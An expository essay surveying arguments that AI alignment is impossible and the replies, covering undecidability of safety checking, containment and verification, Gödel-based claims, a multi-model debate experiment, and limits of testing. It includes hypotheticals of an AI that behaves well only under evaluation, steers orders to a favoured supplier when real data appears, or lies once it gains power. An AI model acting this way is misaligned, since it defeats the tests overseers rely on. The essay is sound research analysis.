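# Claims That AI Alignment Is Impossible in Principle: The Arguments, the Replies and Why the Two Sides Rarely Meet

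## What it means to say that alignment is impossible

AI alignment is the effort to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably act as people intend, or in accordance with human values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces this concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who put a purpose into a machine should be quite sure it is the one they want. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from around 2016, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026). Researchers concerned with highly advanced future systems used it first, and it later spread to the everyday work of getting chatbots to follow instructions and avoid toxic replies.

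Most people who work on alignment as a technical problem think it is hard but possible. Some computer scientists, systems theorists, philosophers and scholars of technology think it cannot succeed, however much work goes into it. These critics mean different things by "alignment" and make stronger or weaker claims of impossibility, so a good reply to one of them may not address the others at all.

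An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of its drug supply. The system forecasts how much of each medicine the wards will need, orders it from wholesalers, tracks expiry dates and, when something runs short, decides which wards get what is left.

### Alignment, containment and verification

People commonly describe alignment as making AI act in accordance with human "intentions or values", as LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes. The "or" hides a good deal. In the intentions sense, the hospital's system is aligned if it does what the chief pharmacist means it to do. That is already more than obeying the letter of an instruction: a literal-minded system with orders never to run out of morphine might buy up the whole region's stock. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence,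 Values, and Alignment*, gives a real case, a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. (Some researchers narrow the sense further, to motive. For them, a system that tries to do what the pharmacist wants and orders the wrong dose out of ignorance is aligned, only not very competent.)

In the values sense, alignment depends on more than what the chief pharmacist wants. If she intends the system to favour rich patients in a shortage and it complies, it is aligned with her intentions, but most people would say it acts against human values.

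Gabriel divides the targets more finely, into instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and also distinguishes two jobs. The technical job is to get a set of principles into a machine so that it reliably follows them. The normative job is to choose the principles. Gabriel doubts that the jobs are independent enough to finish the technical one first and add the principles later, because systems trained to maximise a reward seem to suit moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights. If Gabriel is right, an argument that nobody can do the normative job may also be a problem for the technical one.

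Progress on alignment in one sense can even be a setback in another. Jha and colleagues distinguish systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not pursue aims of their own against human interests. A language model that makes things up less often is more reliable, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object to the improvement because it also makes a system with hidden aims more capable.

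Containment is different from alignment. It limits what a system can do, whatever the system is trying to do, so a contained system may still be thoroughly misaligned. The hospital could cap the system's spending, cut its internet connection except to the wholesalers' order pages, and require a pharmacist's signature for opioids. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which such measures count as "capability control", as opposed to "motivation selection", the attempt to give the machine good aims.

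Verification means establishing whether a system has a given property, and a verifier is a procedure that takes a system and outputs yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has separate sections for defining a system's purpose, building the system, assessing whether it works as specified, and controlling it. For the hospital, deciding that no ward should ever receive a recalled batch is part of defining the system's purpose, while showing that the software never sends one is verification.

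Writers on impossibility often slide between the three ideas. Despite its title, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" by Alfonseca and colleagues is essentially about verification. They count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They prove that no general method can make that prediction. The proof does not apply to a hospital that rejects every order the system places, but that hospital would soon run out of medicines.

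### Five claims under one phrase

Someone who says that alignment is impossible may be making any of at least five claims:

- No procedure can check every system for alignment.
- No amount of testing can show that a given system is aligned.
- No aligned system would stay aligned.
- Nobody can capture human values in a machine.
- "Aligned" does not name a state that a system could be in.

The claim about checking comes from computer science. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what algorithms can decide about programs, implies that no software can correctly determine, for every possible drug-supply program, whether it would harm a patient. A hospital could still check the one program it needs. Its engineers could write a small program whose orders depend on a fixed table of a few thousand stock levels, following rules that everyone at the hospital accepts, and then test every entry in the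 table. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

A reader made the same objection in reply to *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a forum post that proposed a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. The reader argued that a proof ruling out alignment would have to show that nobody can establish *any* positive case, which is a far stronger result than showing that nobody can establish every case.

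Doubts about testing concern what a single system's behaviour can reveal. Suppose two versions of the hospital's software place identical, sensible orders throughout a month of trials, but one has learned to respond to a cue, such as the trial patients' lack of home addresses, and steers business to a favoured supplier whenever real addresses appear. The trial records would be the same for both. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves, under explicit conditions, that if a system can react to signs that it is under evaluation, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish the aligned version from others that comply only under test. Santos-Grueiro allows that evidence from inside the system might distinguish them. The hospital may well own the aligned version, but it cannot learn this from the trials. An engineer could even prove it from the code if both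 versions belong to some simple class of programs for which a complete checker exists.

Suppose the engineer does exactly that, so that the system is aligned, and known to be aligned, on the day it starts work. Over the next twenty years the hospital updates it, connects it to the wholesalers' own AI systems and retrains it on its past orders. Changes that help the machinery keep running tend to survive, and eventually the system suits warehouses and data centres better than it suits patients. Yearly inspections would detect this change but not stop it. The systems theorist Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen defend a much larger version of this argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that built-in controls cannot correct most of the effects that AI components have on their surroundings, that some of those effects help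 the hardware behind them to persist and multiply, and that the conditions this hardware needs are not the conditions people need. The hospital is only an illustration, because *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, restricts it to AI comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, which is far beyond any drug-ordering program.

Most of those who argue that nobody can capture human values in a machine are philosophers. If a hospital has enough of a cancer drug for only six of the ten patients who need it, people may disagree about whether to treat the youngest, the sickest or those who have waited longest. Vinding, in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that people's values conflict too sharply for any single goal to represent them all, and that even one person's present preferences contain far too little information to settle future dilemmas.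 Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, starts from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic human values that cannot all be ranked on one scale, and combines it with two further problems. Spizzirri's argument is narrower because it addresses only specifications that stop being revised once the system is running.

Both could be right about values even if the hospital's system worked well in the intentions sense. The chief pharmacist wants it to keep the shelves stocked and to call her whenever a drug runs short. A verifier confirms that it does both, and it continues to do so for decades. "Aligned with human values" would then describe a state that people can understand but will never know how to build.

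The claim that "aligned" names no such state differs from the other four because it mainly disputes whether it makes sense to ask if a system is aligned. Suppose the hospital had everything the other four rule out: a perfect checker, conclusive tests, a system that never drifts, and a code of values that every patient has signed. If forty hospitals installed the same software, each copy might notice early signs of a shortage and prudently order an extra week's supply. The wholesaler would then run out, even though every copy had followed the code. On this view, the question of whether the software is aligned has no answer, because it treats a feature of the whole arrangement as if it belonged to the program.

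Sympathy for this position is strongest around science and technology studies (STS), the study of how society shapes science and technology and is shaped by them. Its scholars tend to treat a system like the hospital's as sociotechnical, meaning they study the technology together with the people and institutions that build, use and govern it. Computer scientists have made related arguments. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email until someone attaches a malicious link, so a model writing the email lacks the information to distinguish the two. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly elsewhere. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes value alignment as an iterative, two-way process between people and machines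 that needs monitoring for as long as the system runs.

The example of the forty hospitals does not prove the point by itself, because a defender of alignment can reply that each copy *was* aligned and that alignment was not enough. Großmann makes three separate claims: that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable, and that it is not sufficient. The empty wholesaler is evidence for the third. Großmann supports the first by arguing that unless somebody specifies the relevant intention before the outcome is known, almost any harm can be relabelled as "unintended" afterwards, and "misaligned" comes to mean whatever went wrong.

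### Impossible in principle, or too hard to do in time

Something is impossible in principle if logic, mathematics, physics or the concepts involved rule it out, so that no amount of time, money or skill would help. Far more people expect alignment to fail than think it impossible in this sense. *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most pessimistic documents in the field. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did one decisive piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he does not expect humanity to manage even that. Yet he denies that anything in the essay is impossible in principle. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks alignment is likely to fail because they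 have no such textbook, little time and only one chance to get the first dangerous system right.

Many impossibility arguments take the opposite form, combining a firm "cannot" with a demanding standard for alignment. Vinding holds that alignment is impossible "not merely in practice but in principle", but he means that it cannot be solved with any precision. He thinks people can still build rough rules into machines, as a compromise between those who disagree. The proposed prize was for a proof that nobody could ever *guarantee* human control, and a reader doubted that such a proof would deter a developer who was 99.9% certain of control. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. An argument can show that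 maximalist alignment is impossible without ruling out minimalist alignment.

Even a theorem holds only for the problem as stated. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". The same survey defines alignment as a property of a group of systems, each of which gains at least as much from working together as it would if some of them acted out of self-interest. The chief pharmacist could therefore learn very little about her orders from a theorem about alignment in that sense.

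Some results lie between showing that a task is impossible and showing that it is slow. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment rests on a logical contradiction and is "not merely difficult". However, one of the five supporting results is that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Slow methods exist, and many individual cases may be easy. Brcic and Yampolskiy count this sort of intractability as a kind of impossibility because physical limits on memory and computing power put some answers out of reach. That is fair for the worst cases, but the theorem does not settle whether the hospital's software is one of them, which depends on the software itself.

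### Critics who combine the claims, and the boundaries of the field

Most critics make more than one claim. Großmann draws on computability, the limits of monitoring and conflicts between values, while conceding that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Combining arguments like this can make a case look stronger than it is, because the claims are not all compatible. For example, a critic who believes that no state of a system counts as "aligned" cannot also say that aligned systems will drift out of alignment.

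Disciplines also differ in what they count as a contribution to the subject. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) analysed 94 alignment papers using a rubric drawn from anthropology, philosophy and other social sciences, and found that the questions of what human values are, and whose should count, remain under-examined. An engineer might answer that those questions matter but belong to another field. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls this boundary work, meaning the ways a field separates its legitimate contributors and claims from the rest. An engineer does boundary work by classing the case of the ten cancer patients as "ethics, not alignment", and a sociologist does it by dismissing a theorem as only mathematics.

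## No algorithm can check every AI system for safety

The claim about checking has the strongest mathematical support of the five. It rests on a theorem from 1936 that nobody in this debate disputes. The two sides disagree about how much the hospital, or anyone else, can learn from it about the AI systems people want to use.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one general procedure that takes any program and its input and correctly determines whether the program will stop. Running the program and waiting can't show that it will never stop, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

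To prove that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop, suppose that one exists and call it H. We can then write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input, and does the opposite: D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

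Safety inherits the problem through a simple construction. Take any program P, cut off from the outside world so that it can do no harm itself, and write a second program around it:

```
run P
call unsafe_function
```

In the hospital, the unsafe function might dispense a hundred times the usual dose of morphine. If P ever stops, the second line runs and somebody dies. If P runs for ever, the program never reaches the second line. The two-line program is therefore safe exactly when P never halts. Anyone with a perfect safety checker could give it the two-line program and learn whether P halts, for any P at all, and Turing proved that nobody can do that. So there is no perfect safety checker. (P could be a search for a counterexample to some unsettled conjecture in mathematics. A perfect safety checker would settle the conjecture too, which gives an idea of how much one is asking of it.)

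Rice's theorem extends this result from safety to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program computes rather than on how its code is written. Having fewer than a hundred lines is not a semantic property, and is easy to check. The proof uses the same construction. If programs that never answer lack the property, we can take a program Q that has it and build a program that first runs P and then behaves like Q. The combined program has the property exactly when P halts, so deciding the property would decide whether P halts. If programs that never answer have the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

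Even a superintelligent checker would not help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains this with the thesis that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. Quantum computers do some calculations much faster, but they don't expand what is computable. The thesis is a claim about physics rather than a theorem, though Fox regards it as about as secure as such claims get.

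These results rule out a checker that handles every program, always answers, and is always right. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible. It certifies a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects everything else, so a hospital that relied on it would turn down some safe products but never buy a dangerous one.

### From all programs to a superintelligent one

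Alfonseca and colleagues applied the reduction to superintelligence in the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They use a two-line program, HaltHarm, to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. To extend this result to a superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine can simulate any program, that the state of the world it takes as input may contain any program, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, under a definition of containment that excludes simply blocking everything.

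The paper attracted a good deal of press, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) begins by pointing out, as Yampolskiy also concedes, that the result concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, to show that an operating system was correctly implemented.

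The distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is correct but not quite enough to answer the impossibility argument, because even one particular program can behave in ways that no algorithm can predict for every input. The Python interpreter is a single fixed program, yet no algorithm can predict, for every script, whether the interpreter will finish running it. If a superintelligence can likewise run any program it is given, and can also act in the world on the results, then studying it will not yield a method that predicts what it does in every situation.

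This is why Alfonseca and colleagues need their assumption. CSER answer it separately, arguing that engineers could build the AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a machine that ran random programs would hardly count as intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER reply that nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

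There is a further gap in the assumption. The ability to simulate any program is dangerous only if the simulated program can set off the harmful action. Suppose the hospital's system will run any program a supplier sends it, but a separate circuit limits every dose of morphine. The system is universal in Turing's sense, no algorithm can predict everything it will compute, and it still cannot exceed the limit. In HaltHarm the harmful operation comes straight after P with nothing in between, and a designer does not have to build a machine that way. (A limit on morphine is of course a long way from "never harms a human", which nobody knows how to write as a line of code.)

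Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs but dismissed them, arguing that formal verification works only for narrow classes of program such as train scheduling. A superintelligence, they say, would use a Turing-complete language (one in which any computation can be written), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. The point about the language is weak, since programmers write harmless one-line programs in Turing-complete languages every day. The input is a more serious obstacle, because it is hard even to state what a system should do in every condition of the world, let alone prove that it does it. That suggests verifying such a system would be difficult, but computability theory does not show that it would be impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that approximate methods might bring the rate of wrong verdicts arbitrarily close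 to zero, though never to zero.

The 2016 preprint acknowledges this limit more openly. People run billions of programs without proof that opening a phone app will not launch a missile, and in practice they are confident that it won't. The preprint concedes that computability theory cannot determine whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many marks on a blank tape before halting as any machine of its size can. No algorithm identifies busy beavers in general. In 2016 the best known machine with five working states wrote 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about forty others ever halt. They infer that a superintelligent machine, with any number of states, would be harder still to judge.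 In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved the case they cared about, although even for such small machines it took 35 years from the discovery of the record-holder.

Fox objects to a different part of the paper, where Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not know when one had arrived. Fox finds that the theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. A trait might fall outside the theorem if it depends on more than the function a machine computes. For example, two machines can compute the same function while only one is connected to the drug cabinet. This objection is weaker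 against the HaltHarm argument, which reduces harm to halting directly, without using Rice's theorem.

CSER call the unintended consequences of advanced AI a great potential source of risk, and do not claim that such AI will be predictable in practice. Few have followed their advice to avoid arbitrary subroutines, and companies now sell AI agents built to write and run new programs.

### Building from parts that always halt

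Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the undecidability result and give their own version of the proof. They imagine an AI model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if and only if the verdict is "aligned". That verifier cannot be right about the model. They conclude that developers should stop trying to certify whatever training produces and instead start from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties. Any system built from these components using these operations is also provably aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems.

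Melo and colleagues define alignment using a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. They note that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. If its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and one could in principle try them all. Whether the network is aligned is therefore decidable, but brute force is hopeless in practice because even a 125-character message is 1,000 bits, which gives about 10^301 possible inputs.

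Their practical proposal is to skip the search and run the judge on each output as it appears. The system releases an output if the judge approves it and otherwise substitutes a harmless default that the judge is known to accept. The hospital's system might replace a rejected order with a call to the chief pharmacist. The combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever network it contains, so nobody has to predict the network's behavior.

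Halting matters because a judge cannot rule on an output that never comes, but guaranteeing it solves less of the problem than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs P for *n* steps, dispenses the overdose if P has stopped by then, and otherwise does nothing. This program always halts, but it is safe for every *n* exactly when P never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every P whether the program is safe. The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2024) states that ensuring a system halts also makes its other properties decidable. That is true when the inputs are limited as well, as in the neural network example, but not for halting programs in general.

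Melo and colleagues also explain how easily developers lose the guarantee. A language model produces each piece of text in a fixed number of steps, but an agent runs a language model in a loop that may never end. They would add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They want that number small enough to make checking feasible, with on the order of 2^80 possibilities rather than 2^1,000,000, and perhaps 32 final states for human specialists to examine one by one.

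All this depends on having the judge and on the quality of its rules for approving orders. Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the main difficulty, and that decidability is a starting point, not a solution.

### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

The halting problem can in principle be solved for a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states, and once it repeats a state it will loop for ever, so watching it for long enough would settle whether it halts. A single megabit of memory, however, allows 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues argue that the checking computer would have to be far larger than the computer it checks, and that checking that one would take a larger one still.

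Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a stronger answer, directed at Melo and colleagues. (AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.) It uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard language of "for all" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in this language, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a grid, with times along one side and tape positions along the other, and constructs a sentence that some finite grid satisfies exactly when the machine halts. The halting problem therefore arises even when only finite structures are considered.

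Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. An AGI needs that wider guarantee because it may rewrite itself into any of them.

This does not refute Melo and colleagues, who proposed building from an approved list, not certifying every configuration. Any cap on the machine's size also makes the number of configurations finite, though enormous. And Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out a single method that works for all statements, but a particular statement may still have an easy proof. For example, "No order exceeds the limit" is true on hardware of every size if the system always applies the limit as the last step before dispatch.

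Gumbau Mezquita's argument about computing time is stronger. Even for one fixed finite system, the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, so if a standard conjecture holds, no method solves them all in a reasonable time. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but at around 10^44 there are too many to check one by one. From this hardness result Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma: no verifier can be sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and fast. The cautious checker described earlier gives up completeness, the easiest of the three to do without if the hospital only wants to buy one system.

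The more original part of the paper concerns systems that turn themselves into new versions by following an update rule. Gumbau Mezquita asks which programs keep the same safety status after the update, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. Under certain conditions on the rule, this is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. One condition is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

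The paper's corollary does not follow from its theorem. The corollary is that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even when the present version is known to be safe. The paper's own example of an update rule is a counterexample. In it, "safe" means that a program gives an answer to every input, and the update removes all its answers except one. So if the present version is known to be safe, the next version is known to be unsafe. The undecidability in the theorem came entirely from not knowing about the present version. The corollary does hold for some other update rules, for instance if the next version works only when the present one would eventually finish some unrelated calculation. But the theorem's conditions do not guarantee an update rule of that kind.

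A developer can also choose the update rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if a system can change itself only in a small set of permitted ways, none of which turns safe programs into unsafe ones. This restriction takes away some of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

According to the paper, handing the job to another AI does not help, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI must also be an AGI and would need its own supervisor. But the paper also discusses proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action and a fast, simple program checks the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a supervisor can sometimes be less capable than the system it supervises. The AI would, however, have to give up safe actions that have no short proof.

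### The premise about usefulness

These theorems show that no algorithm can check every program for safety, but not that a safe AI cannot exist or that nobody could know one to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita likewise says that undecidability does not make a system unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question. To conclude that no AI worth having can be verified, one must also assume that every such AI lies outside the class of programs that people can check.

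Alfonseca and colleagues assert this premise when they say that work on epidemics, poverty and climate change rules out the restrictions verification needs. Gumbau Mezquita builds it into a definition of general AI, under which a system is general only while it keeps modifying itself without restriction and becomes "narrow" once it stops changing. A model that could do every job a person can do would therefore be narrow AI if its developers had frozen it. Most people would call that model general, and a verifier could in principle examine it.

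Nobody has proved or refuted the premise, and current practice does not settle it. Developers train large models instead of assembling them from proven parts, so the reassurance CSER finds in carefully engineered programs applies to these models only loosely. But developers train models because it is cheap and works well, which is not evidence that a checkable system could not do the same jobs.

### From unprovable truths to uncontrollable behaviour

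A second argument for impossibility starts from Kurt Gödel's work instead of Turing's. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms, if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use this result together with Turing's to argue that misalignment is inevitable. The paper's senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London.

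The proof is in the supplementary information of *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. An AI capable of general intelligence must be computationally universal, and it works within some formal framework. By Gödel's theorem, it will encounter propositions that are true but unprovable in that framework. It must then rely on heuristics or outside data, which leads to unpredictable outcomes. A weaker framework, such as Presburger arithmetic (whole numbers with addition but no multiplication), would keep the AI predictable but is too limited for general intelligence. Any system of constraints added to the AI is another formal framework with its own unprovable truths, so no finite number of controls can make the AI fully predictable.

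A small program shows where this argument goes wrong. It goes through all the proofs in ordinary arithmetic one by one, printing the letter A after each, and switches to printing B if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, the program prints A for ever. But by another of Gödel's theorems, arithmetic cannot then prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program will never print B. That the program never prints B is then a true statement about its behaviour that the framework cannot prove, as the argument requires. But arithmetic can easily prove that the program never prints C. Anyone worried about B can also add a line that changes every B to an A, without knowing whether the program would ever have printed B.

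Even if some truth about a system is unprovable, the truth we care about may still be provable. A statement that cannot be proved in one formal framework may also be provable in a stronger one, as the consistency of arithmetic is in standard set theory. Nor does control require prediction. A hospital can limit morphine doses without predicting what an AI system will order. It is also doubtful that a language model "operates within" a formal framework in the relevant sense, since it chooses its next word without first proving anything.

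The supplement's second argument uses the halting problem. Suppose an agent simulates a Turing machine, and its outputs settle if that machine halts and fluctuate for ever if it does not. No algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether its outputs will settle. This is correct, for the same reason as in the example of the two-line program. The supplement adds that steering an AI is "equally impossible", by the same proof. But the proof is about predicting what arbitrary agents will do if left alone, and a developer who wants an agent's output to settle can make it stop after a thousand steps.

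One version of the Gödelian worry does bear on control. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes an AI that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good, and that is designing a more powerful successor. To trust the successor's reasoning in general, the AI would have to prove that a proof system at least as strong as its own never proves anything false. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, blocks such proofs. An AI that required proof would therefore have trouble approving any successor as capable as itself. This is a real obstacle to one way of keeping a self-improving system safe, but the AI could still approve a successor whose actions had to pass a fixed check, because it would not need to trust all of the successor's reasoning.

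Haider concludes that "complete control" of an AI is impossible, meaning that no one can both predict its actions fully *and* ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Full prediction is such a demanding condition that we can infer little about safety from the failure to meet it, and Haider sensibly ends by recommending risk management. The claim associated with the *PNAS Nexus* article similarly varies in strength. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes "perfect guaranteed alignment" as impossible, while the article describes attempts to enforce uniform alignment as "futile". The first claim is reasonable for systems of unlimited generality, but the second would need a different proof.

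### The debate experiment

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran an experiment to support their proposal that a variety of competing AIs is safer than one controlled AI. They staged ten ethical debates among language models in two settings, on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. In one setting, the speakers were ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's LLaMA and Grok, and a human expert in AI ethics made provocative arguments to shift their views. In the other, the speakers were small open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to act as provocateurs. The debates produced 1,029 comments. Each debate ended after 50 comments, after three repetitive turns in a row, or after 45 minutes.

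The commercial models rarely shifted and stayed positive in tone. The open models shifted often, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs, and their comments fell into more than twelve clusters of meaning. The article interprets the commercial models' behavior as the stability that guardrails provide, and the open models' behavior as a diversity that makes a group of AIs more resilient.

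The comparison cannot show that openness made the difference, because a person provoked one group and two language models provoked the other. The proprietary group also includes LLaMA, whose weights Meta publishes. The measure of opinion change is doubtful too. The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) bases 40% of the score on how far a comment's meaning departs from the recent conversation, 30% on changes in its emotional tone and 30% on changes in the complexity of its text. Repeating the same point more angrily and at greater length could therefore count as a change of opinion. The researchers tuned the weights on the experiment's own data. They also set the threshold for a shift separately for each topic, at the median score minus half the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. When scores are spread symmetrically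 around the median, a quarter of all comments fall below that threshold however calm the debate is, unless the threshold is held at one of its fixed limits (0.3 and 0.7).

The models are several generations old, and TinyLlama was small even when it was released. Newer models might be steadier or easier to sway, and the experiment can't show which. No result could have supported or undermined the proof, because a theorem about arbitrary agents doesn't predict how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes its tone in a debate on euthanasia. The resilience is also an interpretation, since the agents only talked, so no AI could do harm and no rival could stop it. If anything, the steadiness of the commercial models under provocation is modest evidence that training can, at least over 50 comments, keep a system's behaviour within bounds.

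## No amount of testing can show that a system is aligned

A hospital that gives up on a checker for all programs can still test the one system it wants to buy. Suppose it gives the drug-supply software 10,000 trial orders, chosen at random from the kind it will handle in use, and the software gets every one right. If the software's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the software fails on at most about 3 orders in 10,000. Over a million orders, that still allows 300 failures. (The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. A bound of one failure in a billion takes 3 billion of them.)

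The calculation works only if the trial orders are a random sample of the orders to come. If the hospital opens a burns unit, or a pandemic changes what every ward needs, or the software behaves differently when it detects a trial, the bound no longer holds and the trials provide no other. Several philosophers and computer scientists have based arguments against alignment on this limitation. Their reasoning differs, but they all claim that any finite record of good behaviour is consistent with both an aligned system and one that will misbehave under conditions it has not yet met.

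### Arvan's argument from future conditions

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) calls alignment "a fool's errand". He argues that a large language model has so many adjustable parameters, and can receive so many prompts in so many situations, that the number of functions it might have learned is in effect infinite. To know that it is aligned, researchers would have to know how it will behave in all those situations, but they can observe only a few. The most important situations are also the hardest to test. No safety test has examined a model with real power over humanity, so researchers simulate its control of critical infrastructure and hope that the results carry over.

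Arvan then compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every observation before that date fits both functions. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. Giving the model a better goal, such as "what's best for humanity", doesn't help, because that goal also has misaligned readings that fit the same evidence, like the one in the film *I, Robot*, where a machine tries to enslave people to protect them from each other.

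Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The example with the date adapts a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. A stone is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones nobody examines before that date are blue.

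Put this way, the argument is obviously weak because it applies to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that the problem extends well beyond science, and cites Descartes's point that our experiences would be the same if an evil demon caused them. Miners still rightly expect emeralds to be green. If Goodman's puzzle alone shows that nobody can know an AI system is aligned, it also shows that nobody can know a bridge will stand tomorrow.

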